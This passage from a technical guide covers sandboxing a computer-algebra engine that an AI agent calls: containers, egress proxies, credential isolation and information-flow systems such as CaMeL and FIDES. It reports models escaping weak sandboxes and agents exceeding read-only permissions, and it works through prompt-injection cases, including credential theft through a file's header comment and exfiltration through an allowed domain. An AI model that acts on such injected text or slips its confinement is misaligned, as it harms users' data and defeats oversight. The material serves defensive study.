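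Now suppose the header comment leads the model to write a program that tries to steal the cloud credentials. The container has no credentials file, and Podman doesn't copy in the analyst's environment variables, so any access keys stored in those variables are missing too. Even if the program found something worth stealing, it couldn't send it anywhere because the container has no network connection. A careless instruction to delete old results would also fail, because the results folder isn't in the container.

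The container limits what SageMath can do to the laptop, but the program can still give a wrong answer or print text that misleads the model when the harness returns it.

The plugin runs SageMath only if Podman is in *rootless* mode, in which even the container's administrator account has no more authority on the laptop than the analyst has. This limits the damage if a program escapes through a flaw in the kernel. LM Studio claims only that the plugin should protect the host from ordinary and model-written code, which is a roughly accurate claim for a container. A virtual machine would be safer for running programs from determined attackers.

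The analyst also has to trust the *image*, the package of files from which Podman creates the container. By default, the plugin uses the SageMath image labeled "latest", and it never downloads an image during a call. LM Studio suggests naming one tested image by its digest, a fingerprint of its contents, so that the same version runs every time and no one can replace the image unnoticed.

### Why algebra needs limits

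The time and memory a calculation needs can be very hard to predict from the request. Expanding (w + x + y + z)¹⁰⁰ gives 176,851 terms. Changing the exponent to 1000 adds one character to the program, but the result has 167,668,501 terms and would fill many gigabytes of memory.

A simple formula gives the number of terms in that example, but many calculations have no such formula. To solve a system of polynomial equations, SageMath often computes a *Gröbner basis*, an equivalent system that is easier to solve. If the original equations have degree 2 and *n* variables, a known upper bound on the degrees in the basis is

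2 · 4^(2^(*n*−1)).

The bound is 512 for three variables and more than 8 billion for five. Most systems in practice stay far below it, but it is often hard to tell in advance which ones will. The practical approach is to start the calculation and stop it if it uses too many resources.

A sandbox needs several limits because programs can run out of control in different ways. An endless loop may use almost no memory, so only a time limit stops it. A large algebraic expansion might exhaust the machine's memory well before it reaches the time limit. A program that keeps starting copies of itself needs a limit on the number of processes.

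It also matters which component enforces the limits. Podman uses *control groups*, a Linux feature that has the kernel count memory and processor time. Sandlock instead uses a supervising process to add up the memory that a program requests. Wang and Zheng consider this method adequate for buggy programs but recommend control groups against deliberate attempts to exhaust memory. Counting requests can also stop harmless calculations, since some mathematical libraries reserve much more memory than they use.

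Strict limits also block useful mathematics. Ten seconds is enough for an exponential fit, but many research calculations take minutes, so LM Studio's plugin lets the user raise the limit to ten minutes. The harness should report to the model which limit stopped a calculation. If the calculation ran out of memory, more time won't help, and the model needs a different method.

Because models retry, the harness needs a limit on the whole task as well as on each call. A hundred calls of ten minutes each would occupy the laptop for almost 17 hours.

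### Sessions that last between calls

LM Studio's plugin discards its state after each call. Other tools, such as XBP Europe's SageMath server, keep a session open so that the model can reuse earlier variables. This saves SageMath's start-up time, and a matrix that took nine minutes to compute remains available for the next call.

Damage also persists through a long session. If the header comment leads the model to run a program that changes how a fitting function works, later fits in the same session may be wrong, even on data from a trusted source. Private data, such as last year's measurements, also accumulate in the session, and a program influenced by a later file from a stranger could read them.

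The danger is greater when several people use the same service. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) cites an examination of the sandbox that OpenAI provided for its GPT models. The examination found that files a user uploaded in one session were accessible from another. This could happen even if the sandbox protected OpenAI's servers.

Files that outlast the session carry the same risk. Anthropic warns that a malicious instruction in an agent's memory or a shared folder returns each time the agent starts. Restarting SageMath removes altered functions but not a malicious file in a folder that the next session will open.

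A reasonable compromise is to keep a session for one task and then delete it. If the next task needs a result, the harness can save it as plain numbers or text rather than as a pickle file, which could contain hidden code.

Sandlock might make starting afresh faster, because it can load a program once and then *fork* it, making copies that share the loaded data until one of them changes something. In Wang and Zheng's test, making 1,000 confined copies took about 0.53 seconds. A harness could load SageMath once and give every call a clean copy. Wang and Zheng didn't test this with SageMath, and such a large program would probably take longer to copy.

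### The sandboxes in Codex and Claude

OpenAI and Anthropic use different sandboxes for different products:

| Product | Boundary | Files a program can reach by default | What the boundary doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex on the user's machine | Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux, OpenAI's own design on Windows | Reads almost everything, writes to the project and temporary folders | Web search, and calls to apps and MCP servers, which have separate controls |
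| Codex in the cloud | Container on OpenAI's servers | Files in the container | The setup phase, which has network access |
| Code execution in claude.ai | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Files in the current session | Connectors to other services |
| Claude Code's local sandbox | Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux | Reads most of the machine, writes to the project and temporary folders | Claude's file and web tools, hooks, local MCP servers and other helper programs |
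| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's computer | The folder the user selected and Claude's settings folder | The harness and local MCP servers |

The sandboxes on the companies' own servers are easier to secure because they never contain the analyst's SSH key and the provider can discard them after use. In Codex's cloud version, a setup phase can download packages and use secret keys. Codex then removes the keys and, by default, turns off the network before the model starts.

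#### Local sandboxes that can read the SSH key

The local sandboxes are weaker because developers want an agent to use their real files and tools. Both Codex and Claude Code restrict writing more than reading. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, a sandboxed command can read most of the machine by default, including SSH keys and cloud credentials. It also inherits any secrets in Claude Code's environment variables. Users can block these reads by changing the settings.

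By default, the main protection against theft is restricted network access. A SageMath program in Claude Code's sandbox could still read the SSH key and print it into the conversation. The key would then reach the model's provider, and another tool outside the sandbox might send it elsewhere. The LM Studio container is safer for a curve fit because it doesn't contain the key.

Both products protect the settings that control them. Codex makes its configuration folder and the project's version-control data read-only, even though both are inside a folder where the model can otherwise write. This would have blocked an attack like the one on Amp, in which the agent edited its own list of permitted commands.

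Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and on Windows it works only inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux. Codex applies its sandbox automatically in the default mode. Users can switch it off, though OpenAI uses administrator-controlled settings to prevent its own staff from doing so.

#### Where an MCP server runs

Whether SageMath runs inside the sandbox can depend on how the model calls it. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, programs started by a sandboxed command inherit its limits. Claude Code works the same way. If the model starts SageMath with a shell command, SageMath and everything it starts are inside the sandbox.

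If the analyst installs SageMath as a local MCP server, Claude Code starts that server outside its sandbox with the analyst's full access, even when the sandbox is turned on. To isolate SageMath, the analyst would need to run the MCP server in its own container or use a server that starts a container for each calculation.

Claude Cowork has the same gap despite its stronger boundary. Anthropic moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine because they were harder to audit there, broke when the virtual machine updated, and couldn't work with databases and other programs on the computer. These are good practical reasons, and administrators can decide which servers to permit. But someone who knows only that Cowork uses a virtual machine might wrongly assume that SageMath runs inside it.

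Anthropic also moved Cowork's *agent loop*, the part of the harness that exchanges messages with the model, out of the virtual machine. Before this change, the whole product was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start. Now Claude can help diagnose the fault. Anthropic judged the added security risk to be small because the model's code still runs inside the virtual machine.

Cowork can share a folder as read-only, read and write, or read and write without deletion. The last option would stop a program from deleting the analyst's old results, but the program may still overwrite them. Read-only access is better for results the analyst wants to keep.

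#### OpenAI's sandbox for Windows

In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen explains why OpenAI rejected Windows' existing tools for sandboxing Codex. One suited programs that know in advance which files they need, which a coding agent doesn't. Another, a disposable virtual machine, was separate from the developer's real project and unavailable on the Home edition of Windows.

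OpenAI's first prototype controlled file writes well. It gave the sandbox its own identity, and Windows allowed a write only if both the user and that identity had permission. To limit network access, it set environment variables that sent common tools to a dead address. This blocked many ordinary requests, but hostile code could have ignored the variables.

The current version runs commands under separate Windows accounts, and firewall rules block all outgoing traffic from one of them, however a program tries to connect. Someone with administrator rights has to approve the setup, but that seems worthwhile because a network limit does little to protect the credentials a program can read if the program can ignore the limit.

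Codex's sandbox on Linux has kept its purpose but changed its mechanism. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, found that Codex used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to block the network. OpenAI now lists bubblewrap and seccomp as the default. Knowing the name of a product's sandbox is therefore of little use without knowing the version and the settings in use.

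### Sandlock's fixed rules and supervisor

Sandlock is for people who want to confine many short programs on their own machine without administrator rights. It gives the kernel any rules known before the program starts, such as "read only this folder", through Landlock or seccomp. When a decision depends on what the program does later, such as which host it tries to contact, the kernel pauses the system call and passes the decision to Sandlock's supervisor.

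The supervisor makes its own copy of the address, checks it, and uses that copy to open the connection itself. If it only approved the address and let the program continue with the call, another part of the program could change the address after the check. If Sandlock can't enforce a rule safely, it refuses the operation.

Sandlock can also hold back changes to files. It records writes and deletions in a separate layer, while the program sees them as if they had happened. When the program ends, the user can inspect the changes before applying or discarding them. The analyst who asks the model to clear out old results could see a list of the files to be deleted before losing any of them.

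Wang and Zheng ran ten checks of Sandlock's rules, and all ten passed. For example, a program could read a folder on its list but no folder outside it, and a program that tried to start too many processes got an error. The checks confirm that the features work in simple cases, but don't measure how well Sandlock resists a skilled attacker. Wang and Zheng say Sandlock isn't meant to stop attacks that exploit flaws in the Linux kernel. For services shared by people who may attack each other, they recommend small virtual machines instead.

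The analyst's laptop would need Linux 6.12 or later, since Sandlock does not run with weaker kernel support. Sandlock's supervisor would also be part of the trusted computing base, because a bug in it could cause it to approve the wrong connection.

### AgentBouncer's system-call checks

A fixed sandbox requires someone to decide in advance which files a task needs. Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, let a language model make some of these decisions while a coding agent works. AgentBouncer intercepts system calls for files, programs, processes and the network before the kernel carries them out. It decides each one as follows:

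1. It looks for an earlier decision on the same request.
2. If it finds none, it checks a list of 60 general permissions, such as running standard system programs.
3. It then checks whether the model has already approved the whole folder or group of addresses.
4. If nothing matches, the model judges whether the request is safe and whether the task needs it. It refuses unsafe requests. The less necessary a request seems, the surer the model must be that it is safe.

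Whether an edit should be allowed depends on the task. If a user asks an agent to change which folders the shell searches for programs, the agent may need to edit the shell's startup file. If the user asks it to update a README file, AgentBouncer should block edits to the startup file.

Joos and Pradel tested this with 85 attack goals, such as stealing data or deleting system files. While the agent tried to fix real software problems, they delivered each goal in four ways: through instructions in the task, a malicious tool, a harmful script already on the machine, and code hidden in the project.

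| Configuration | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 99.41% | 71.47% |
| AgentSentinel, which reacts after an event | 33.82% | 76.47% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.59% | 72.94% |
| AgentBouncer with its fixed permissions only | 0% | 8.24% |

AgentSentinel also used a model to judge events. Its main weakness was that it stopped a program only after the event had occurred, and in 24 attacks the program had already done all the intended damage by then. AgentBouncer can refuse one system call and let the rest of the program continue, and many programs recover from the refusal. AgentBouncer caused only 0.25% of harmless tool calls to fail.

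The version with fixed permissions stopped every attack because it refused nearly everything, including changes to the project's files. This is good evidence against using one general list for all programming tasks, but not against using a fixed sandbox for a curve fit, which needs a known file and no network. Joos and Pradel say that fixed rules may be enough when a task has a predictable pattern.

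Most of the 36 successful attacks took steps that weren't clearly harmful by themselves, such as reading a possibly sensitive file without sending it anywhere. Others wrote malicious code to a startup file. The input to AgentBouncer's model identified the file the program was trying to change but not what it would write, so system calls only partly close the semantic gap.

The checks added 47 seconds, or 79%, to an average task and less than half a cent in model costs. Both figures would have been far higher without the permission list and stored decisions, because a typical task produced about 28,000 requests and the model had to judge only about eight of them. Judging every request one after another would have taken more than a day per task.

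With AgentBouncer, 10.59% of attacks still succeed, which is too many for it to be the only protection for cloud credentials. It would be more useful inside a container, where it could check access to the files that the container has to share. Joos and Pradel tested it only with a coding agent, so its performance on SageMath programs is unknown.

### Models that leave weak sandboxes

Language models sometimes escape weak sandboxes to finish a task, even when nobody has asked them to attack anything. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported that Anthropic said its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was less likely to escape sandboxes in controlled tests.

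The improvement may apply beyond Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, is the same underlying model with extra safeguards.

A model that is less likely to escape its sandbox might still escape, so a developer would do better to find the sandbox's gaps first than to rely on the model not to use them.

### Testing a sandbox with SandboxEval

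Rabin and colleagues built SandboxEval to find such gaps. It consists of 51 handwritten Python tests that a developer runs inside the sandbox:

- 19 tests look for information about the system, its folders and its files.
- 17 try to find, read, change or run files, or to change who may use them.
- 8 try to communicate with the outside world.
- 7 check for dangerous operations, such as filling the disk or shutting down the machine.

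Rabin and colleagues ran the tests on Dyff, a platform for evaluating AI systems. Dyff runs untrusted code as an ordinary user in a gVisor container with resource limits and almost no network access. It blocked all the attempts at outside communication and dangerous operations. The code could write to only two of the system's top-level folders, one for temporary files and one for process information.

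The tests also found keys, network addresses and hashes in environment variables, which led to a review of whether the container needed them. An exposed key is easy to overlook because the sandbox otherwise works normally, and a developer may not know that the container received it.

Unsurprisingly, the tests that tried to communicate with outside servers or force a shutdown succeeded on an ordinary research laptop without a sandbox. This matters because, in Rabin and colleagues' experience, individual researchers run model-written code this way.

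SandboxEval is better at detecting common configuration mistakes than at measuring resistance to skilled attacks. To avoid causing damage, Rabin and colleagues replaced some dangerous actions with safer tests, such as checking whether a folder was writable instead of filling the disk. The tests also don't cover unknown flaws in gVisor or the kernel. Passing all 51 would therefore show that the expected limits are in place, but not that escape is impossible.

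The analyst could apply the same idea to SageMath with a few harmless programs. One could check whether a dummy credentials file on the laptop is visible, another could list the names of environment variables, and a third could try to contact a server the analyst controls. The analyst should run these through the same tool the model uses, because a test from Claude Code's sandboxed shell might pass while the SageMath MCP server, running outside the sandbox, still has access to the laptop's files, environment variables and network.

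## Controlling network access, credentials and the flow of data

To steal the analyst's cloud credentials through a curve fit, an attacker needs access to the credentials, a way to put instructions in front of the model, and a channel for sending data out. The laboratory's file can carry the instructions. SageMath provides the access and the channel because it runs under the analyst's account, where it can open the credentials file and connect to the network. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft. The untrusted text is the hardest to remove because the analyst's task is to work on a stranger's file, so the remaining options are to block SageMath's access to the credentials or to close the channel.

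Flowsh (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) is a command shell for AI agents that tracks what data each command reads. Kim and colleagues ran an agent three times on each of 17 office and programming tasks, with Flowsh set to block any action it couldn't establish was safe.

| Data the task needed | Runs completed with nobody to approve exceptions |
|---|---|
| Trusted and public | 3 of 3 |
| Trusted and private | 15 of 15 |
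| Untrusted and public | 6 of 6 |
| Untrusted and private | 6 of 27 |

The restrictions reduced the number of completed runs only when a task mixed private data with untrusted data, though two of the rows cover only one or two tasks. When an ideal approver answered Flowsh's requests, the agent completed 21 of the 27 runs on these mixed-data tasks.

Blocking network access prevents data theft but not other damage. In 11 of Kim and colleagues' 19 attack scenarios, the attacker wanted to overwrite a file that runs code later, and overwriting a file doesn't require a network connection.

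### An egress proxy, step by step

The simplest egress control is to have no network, as in the LM Studio container. But suppose the fit also needs a calibration table from the laboratory's server, data.lab.example. The analyst could then use an *egress proxy*, a program outside the sandbox that receives every network request from inside and forwards only those that its rules permit. The rules can start from nothing and open up gradually:

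1. **Refuse everything.** The sandbox has no network connection of its own, only a local socket that leads to the proxy. Environment variables direct ordinary programs to that socket. A program that ignores the variables reaches nothing, whereas in OpenAI's first Windows prototype the variables were the only barrier.
2. **Check the domain.** The proxy forwards requests to data.lab.example and refuses all other destinations.
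3. **Check the method.** Web requests state what kind of request they are. GET normally fetches something and POST normally submits something, so the proxy allows only GET.
4. **Check the path.** The proxy allows the address of the calibration table and no other page on the server.
5. **Check the account.** If the server requires a login, the proxy allows only requests that carry the analyst's own read-only credential.

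The finished rule is short:

```
allow   domain   data.lab.example
        method   GET
        path     /calibration/2026.csv
        account  analyst, read-only
refuse  everything else
```

Checking only the HTTP method is weak protection, because a GET request can carry data in its URL, which the receiving server can store. Flowsh therefore treats every request as sending information. Kim and colleagues cite OpenAI agents that had permission only to read the web, yet wrote to a public wiki and communicated with other agents there. Allowing only an exact path with no extra parameters leaves a program much less room to send data in the URL. Looking up a domain's IP address also sends the domain name to an outside server, so the proxy should handle lookups too.

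Most web traffic is encrypted, which hides everything in the list after the domain. To check the method, path or account, the proxy has to decrypt each request and encrypt it again, so programs in the sandbox must accept the proxy's certificate as if it were the website's. The proxy can then read all their traffic, which makes it part of the trusted computing base.

### The network policy for Codex

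OpenAI filters network access for its own staff's use of Codex mainly by domain. Its published policy allows Microsoft's login site and all subdomains of openai.com, and blocks pastebin.com, a site where anyone can post text. Any unfamiliar domain needs approval. Web searches return pages from a cache OpenAI maintains, so a search doesn't contact the live site.

Domain matching is easy to get wrong. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a rule for `*.example.com` covers api.example.com but not example.com itself, a rule for `example.com` covers only that exact name, and a rule for `**.example.com` covers both. If one rule allows a domain and another denies it, the domain is blocked. Codex also blocks addresses on the user's own machine and private network by default, even when an allowed name resolves to one. Programs at those addresses often accept requests from nearby machines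 without a password. OpenAI's staff policy lets Codex contact programs on the developer's own machine, which is useful for testing a website but also exposes any other program listening there.

An attacker who controls a domain can change its address between the check and the connection, which is called *DNS rebinding*. Codex looks up the address first and refuses private ones, but OpenAI describes this as a best effort and recommends a lower-level control against determined attackers. Sandlock fully prevents the attack by connecting to the same address that passed the check.

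Codex's proxy is also off by default. This is harmless while network access is off, but a user who turns on network access and forgets to turn on the proxy gives every command unrestricted access to the network.

### Theft through an approved domain

Anthropic's phishing exercise succeeded in stealing credentials in 24 of 25 runs. A list of allowed domains would probably have stopped the theft, because no real task needed the address that received the credentials. Anthropic concluded that only controls in the environment could have prevented it, through an egress rule that blocks the request regardless of the reason for it and a file boundary that keeps the credentials out of reach. The prompt still posed a risk after the exercise, because staff discussed it on Slack, which some of the company's agents read. When someone pointed this out, they added a marker to the thread that would reveal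 if an agent had picked up the prompt.

A domain list failed in the other case, which an outside party reported to Anthropic. Claude Cowork's virtual machine has to contact Anthropic's service, so the proxy allowed that domain. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder, and uploaded them to that account. The proxy forwarded the upload because the destination was on the list.

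Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine that forwards a request to Anthropic's service only if it carries the token issued to that machine for that session, so a request with the attacker's key fails. The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the sender's behalf. Anthropic put the proxy in the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. But because the proxy runs in the same virtual machine as the code it restricts, a program that took over the machine's kernel could probably bypass it.

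Anthropic now thinks of an allowed domain as a grant of capabilities. Allowing a domain permits every function that anyone can reach there, including functions added after the administrator wrote the rule. For example, suppose a rule allows all of data.lab.example so that SageMath can download a table. If the site also has a form for uploading measurements, SageMath can use it to upload the analyst's files. The same applies to the rule for all of openai.com's subdomains. OpenAI ties Codex's own login to the company's workspace, but this doesn't control which account another program uses when it contacts an allowed domain.

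Anthropic's custom proxy failed, while the hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp held. An analyst who needs a proxy should therefore prefer an established one and write only its rules.

### Credentials that never enter the sandbox

The calibration server might require an access key. If the analyst puts the key in an environment variable in the sandbox, any SageMath program can print it. A better arrangement keeps the key outside and lets the proxy add it:

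1. SageMath requests the calibration table without a key.
2. The proxy checks the request against its rules.
3. The proxy adds the key and forwards the request.
4. The server returns the table, and the proxy passes it to SageMath.

SageMath can't copy the key but can still misuse it during the session, because the proxy adds the key to any request that passes the rules. The key should therefore permit as little as possible, which here means only downloads.

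Some programs have to hold a credential, usually a token that expires soon and works for only one session. A stolen session token stops working when the session ends, whereas a stolen SSH key works until someone notices and replaces it. Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the computer's protected store and gives the virtual machine a token with fewer rights, which Anthropic can cancel without logging the user out. OpenAI also keeps Codex's login credentials in the operating system's protected store.

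Preventing the Cowork theft required the account check. Keeping credentials out of the sandbox would not have stopped it, because the attacker supplied their own key. In the phishing case, credentials did need to be kept out of the sandbox, because the attacker wanted the employee's own.

### Labels that follow the data

An egress proxy restricts only the traffic that passes through it. If SageMath prints a private file into the conversation, the model could still email the text through a different tool. *Information-flow control* covers such cases by labeling each piece of data and keeping the label attached wherever the data goes.

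Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use labels with two parts. The first records whether the data is trusted, and the second lists the people who may read it. When a program combines two values, the result is untrusted if either input was, and its readers are the people who may read both:

(*t*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*t*₂, *R*₂) = (untrusted if *t*₁ or *t*₂ is untrusted, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂)

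Suppose the analyst wants to compare the laboratory's measurements with last year's and email the result to a colleague, Mara:

| Data | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| measurements.csv | No | The analyst and Mara |
| Last year's data | Yes | The analyst |
| Comparison of the two | No | The analyst |

Costa and colleagues then check each tool call against two rules. An action with serious consequences may go ahead only if untrusted data didn't influence the decision to take it. Data may leave only if every recipient is on the data's list of permitted readers. The second rule blocks the email, because Mara isn't allowed to read last year's data. If the email contained only a fit to measurements.csv, it would pass.

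Under the first rule, once an ordinary agent's model has read the header comment, the harness must refuse every serious action for the rest of the conversation, because the comment may have influenced any later decision. CaMeL and FIDES both avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, fixes its plan before reading any untrusted data. It uses two models, as *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL's interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

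If the analyst asks for an exponential fit and an email to Mara, the plan might be:

```
data = read_file("measurements.csv")
fit  = fit_curve(data, "exponential")
send_email(to="mara@example.org", body=fit)
```

The privileged model writes all three lines without seeing the file, so the file's header comment can't add a fourth. The interpreter stores the file's contents in the variable `data` and labels every value with its source and permitted readers. Before each tool call, it runs a policy function that uses these labels to allow or refuse the call.

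The policy is necessary because a correct plan can still use corrupted values. Suppose the analyst asks CaMeL to send the fit to the contact named in the file. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and a hostile comment could make it return the attacker's address instead. That address keeps its untrusted label, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient blocks the call. If the plan has branches, untrusted data can also influence which one runs, but it can't create a new one.

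This design suits SageMath in one respect, because the privileged model could write a whole SageMath program before anyone opens the file, and SageMath would treat the header comment as text to skip. But the model can't read the first few lines to find out what the columns mean, so it has to anticipate the file's format when it writes the plan. If the fit fails, the program can try different starting values only if the plan already included a second attempt.

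The guarantee also does not cover instructions that one agent sends to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built teams in which every agent used CaMeL and found that an attack could still succeed. One agent copied untrusted text into its request to a second agent, whose privileged model treated the request as coming from its user. An analyst who gives SageMath its own specialised agent would face this problem. Peters-Gill and colleagues solved it by sending instructions and data separately and having the interpreter refuse any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

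### FIDES

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model decide one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. For the curve fit:

1. The planner calls the tool that reads measurements.csv. FIDES stores the untrusted contents and returns a name such as `#file_0`.
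2. The planner calls fit_curve with `#file_0`. FIDES substitutes the real data, checks the labels against the policy, and runs the call.
3. FIDES gives the result the combined label of the call and all its inputs, and stores it under another name.
4. The planner calls the email tool with Mara's address and the name of the result. FIDES checks the labels again before it sends anything.

If a label violates the policy, FIDES blocks the call and returns a message about the violation so the planner can try another approach.

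When the planner needs to know what a variable contains, it can ask to see the contents, but the conversation then takes on their label. Alternatively, it can ask an isolated model a question and restrict the form of the answer. For example, the isolated model could read the header comment and report whether the second column is in volts or millivolts. With only two options, the answer carries a single bit. Costa and colleagues extend the labels to record this limit, so a policy can accept a two-option answer from an untrusted source while rejecting free text from it. The laboratory could still lie about the units, but it couldn't pass the planner an instruction to read the credentials.

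Both systems assume that the user's request is trustworthy, but in the phishing exercise it wasn't. Whether labels would have helped depends on the policy. Flowsh's standard policy lets a command send private data out if nothing untrusted has influenced the command, on the assumption that the user intended it. A prompt that an employee pastes in counts as trusted, so this policy would probably have allowed the theft. Kim and colleagues note that an administrator can remove this exception, but the system would then request approval for harmless work more often.

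### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The completion rates below are averages over AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, without an attack:

| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 50% |

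Hiding untrusted text stopped most attacks, and the label checks stopped the rest. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted three successful attacks against the full system, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and judged that none was real. The perfect score is less surprising given that they labelled a field untrusted whenever one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. In practice, whoever assigns the labels won't know where the attack will be.

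Under its policy, FIDES should refuse many of the lost tasks. For example, several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks, and with o1, a stronger model, it completed 16 points more. Microsoft has since released FIDES in its Agent Framework toolkit.

Outside tests of CaMeL also found that it gains security at the expense of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version on AgentDojo, where none of 629 attacks succeeded but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Progent, which checks calls against a policy without tracking data, completed 59 and let 24 attacks through. In *Kairos* (2026), CaMeL's average attack success rate was 0.2% with one model and 0.4% with another, compared with 11.5% and 5.4% for Progent. Both papers present competing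 systems and may not have configured CaMeL and Progent ideally. Still, Progent's attack success rate was higher in both papers than the 1.0% in its developers' own tests.

CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents. Using CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They turned off CaMeL's data policies, so these drops come from fixed plans alone. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%, and to zero once instructions and data travelled separately. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so this benchmark can no longer measure how much CaMeL helps such a model. Attacks adapted to the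 model succeed more often than AgentDojo's fixed attacks.

The designs also differ in how much computation they need. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a token overhead of 1.88× for a CaMeL design and 29.6× for a FIDES design (tokens are the units of text that models process). FIDES sends the planner the whole history at every step, while CaMeL plans once.

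### The label on a computed result

Labels are easy to track through a tool that copies a file but harder to track through SageMath, because the harness can't determine from outside which inputs affected which part of the output. If a program opens measurements.csv and last year's data and prints two numbers, each number may depend on one file or both.

It is safest to give a program's output the combined label of everything the program could have used. *SPA* (2026) applies this rule to its isolated model, so that nobody can turn untrusted text into trusted text by passing it through the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the flow of labels through language models an open problem, for which combining all the input labels is currently the only sound option. The same rule should apply to an algebra system when it runs arbitrary programs.

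"Everything it could have used" is a very broad category for SageMath on the analyst's laptop, since it includes the SSH key. Flowsh narrows it by watching what each command opens. For a command *c*, the label is

ℓ(*c*) = ℓ(conversation) ⊔ ℓ(arguments) ⊔ ℓ(files opened) ⊔ ℓ(sites contacted).

Flowsh treats opening a file as reading all of it, and the resulting label applies to everything the command prints or writes. It stores the labels with the files, so they survive into later sessions. Before forwarding a network request, Flowsh checks the command's label so far. A SageMath program that had opened last year's data could no longer contact data.lab.example if anything it had used was untrusted, even if the request had nothing to do with last year's data.

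Under Flowsh's example configuration, the analyst would need to label SageMath's installation as trusted and public before using it. SageMath loads many of its own files when it starts, and the configuration treats unlabeled files as untrusted and private to the user. Without the new labels, every calculation, even 2 + 2, would get the most restrictive label. Flowsh also ends every process when a command finishes, so it can't support a SageMath session that lasts between calls.

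In Kim and colleagues' tests with an ideal approver, Flowsh needed 1.2 approvals per completed office or programming task, compared with 6.7 for a permissive sandbox that required approval for every action it couldn't guarantee. The agent completed 88% of the runs with Flowsh and 96% with the sandbox. Each command took 0.4 to 1 second with Flowsh instead of less than 0.1, which hardly matters for an engine as slow to start as SageMath.

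Some researchers try to estimate which inputs actually influenced an output. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tracker that looks for influence in the meaning of the text. On a benchmark built for the purpose, NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the real flows, and 92.1% of its reports were correct, compared with 54.0% and 50.5% for FIDES. This is a large improvement for investigating what happened, but NeuroTaint still missed about one flow in fifteen, so it can't guarantee that private data stays private.

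The analyst can get a more accurate label with a much simpler system by limiting what SageMath receives. If a fresh container holds only SageMath and measurements.csv, no other private data can affect the result, so the output takes that file's label. Starting a new container for the next task also prevents labels from accumulating across tasks.

A restrictive label may still be too cautious for the two parameters of a curve fit. They are untrusted because the laboratory's data determined them, but a tool that accepts only two numbers can't pass on a sentence telling the model to read a credentials file, so a policy could reasonably let the model see them. The parameters could still leak a secret, because two 64-bit floating-point numbers hold 128 bits, enough for a program to hide part of a key in their digits. Rounding each to three significant figures before sending them to Mara is a sensible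 precaution. It leaves about 20 bits, plus the signs and orders of magnitude, and a fit to noisy measurements rarely justifies more digits anyway.

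## Checking the engine's answers independently

A container without credentials or a network connection protects the analyst's laptop, but SageMath can still return the wrong parameters when it runs inside the container. The model might have fitted the wrong column, SageMath might have a bug, or an earlier program in the same session might have changed the fitting function. The sandbox doesn't block these errors because none of them involves a forbidden file or connection.

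SageMath can also return a correct result for the wrong input, for instance when a client rounds a large integer before sending it. In Glama's example, 10³⁰ reaches the server as 1000000000000000019884624838656, and SageMath would factor that number without reporting an error. The harness has to check the answer itself to catch such mistakes.

### Engine output as untrusted input

SageMath's output can contain a prompt injection, because it may repeat the header comment in the laboratory's file. Running SageMath in a sandbox doesn't change this text, so the harness should treat the output as no more trustworthy than the file.

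Checking the mathematics in an engine's output doesn't make the rest of the text safe. Suppose SageMath's output contains the correct factors of an integer, followed by an instruction to read the cloud credentials. The factors pass the check, but the model still reads the instruction if the harness forwards the whole output. A safer harness extracts the factors, checks them, and sends the model only those numbers in a new message.

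This is harder when a calculation fails, because the model usually needs the error message to fix its program. The harness can limit the message's length and label it as untrusted, as FIDES does with tool results.

### Answers that come with a certificate

A *certificate* is information that lets a simple program confirm an answer without trusting the engine that found it. Factoring is a simple example. SageMath factors 147573952589676412927 into 193707721 and 761838257287, and the harness multiplies the two factors to check that they give the original number. Multiplying the factors of a 300-digit integer takes a tiny fraction of a second, even though finding them may be infeasible.

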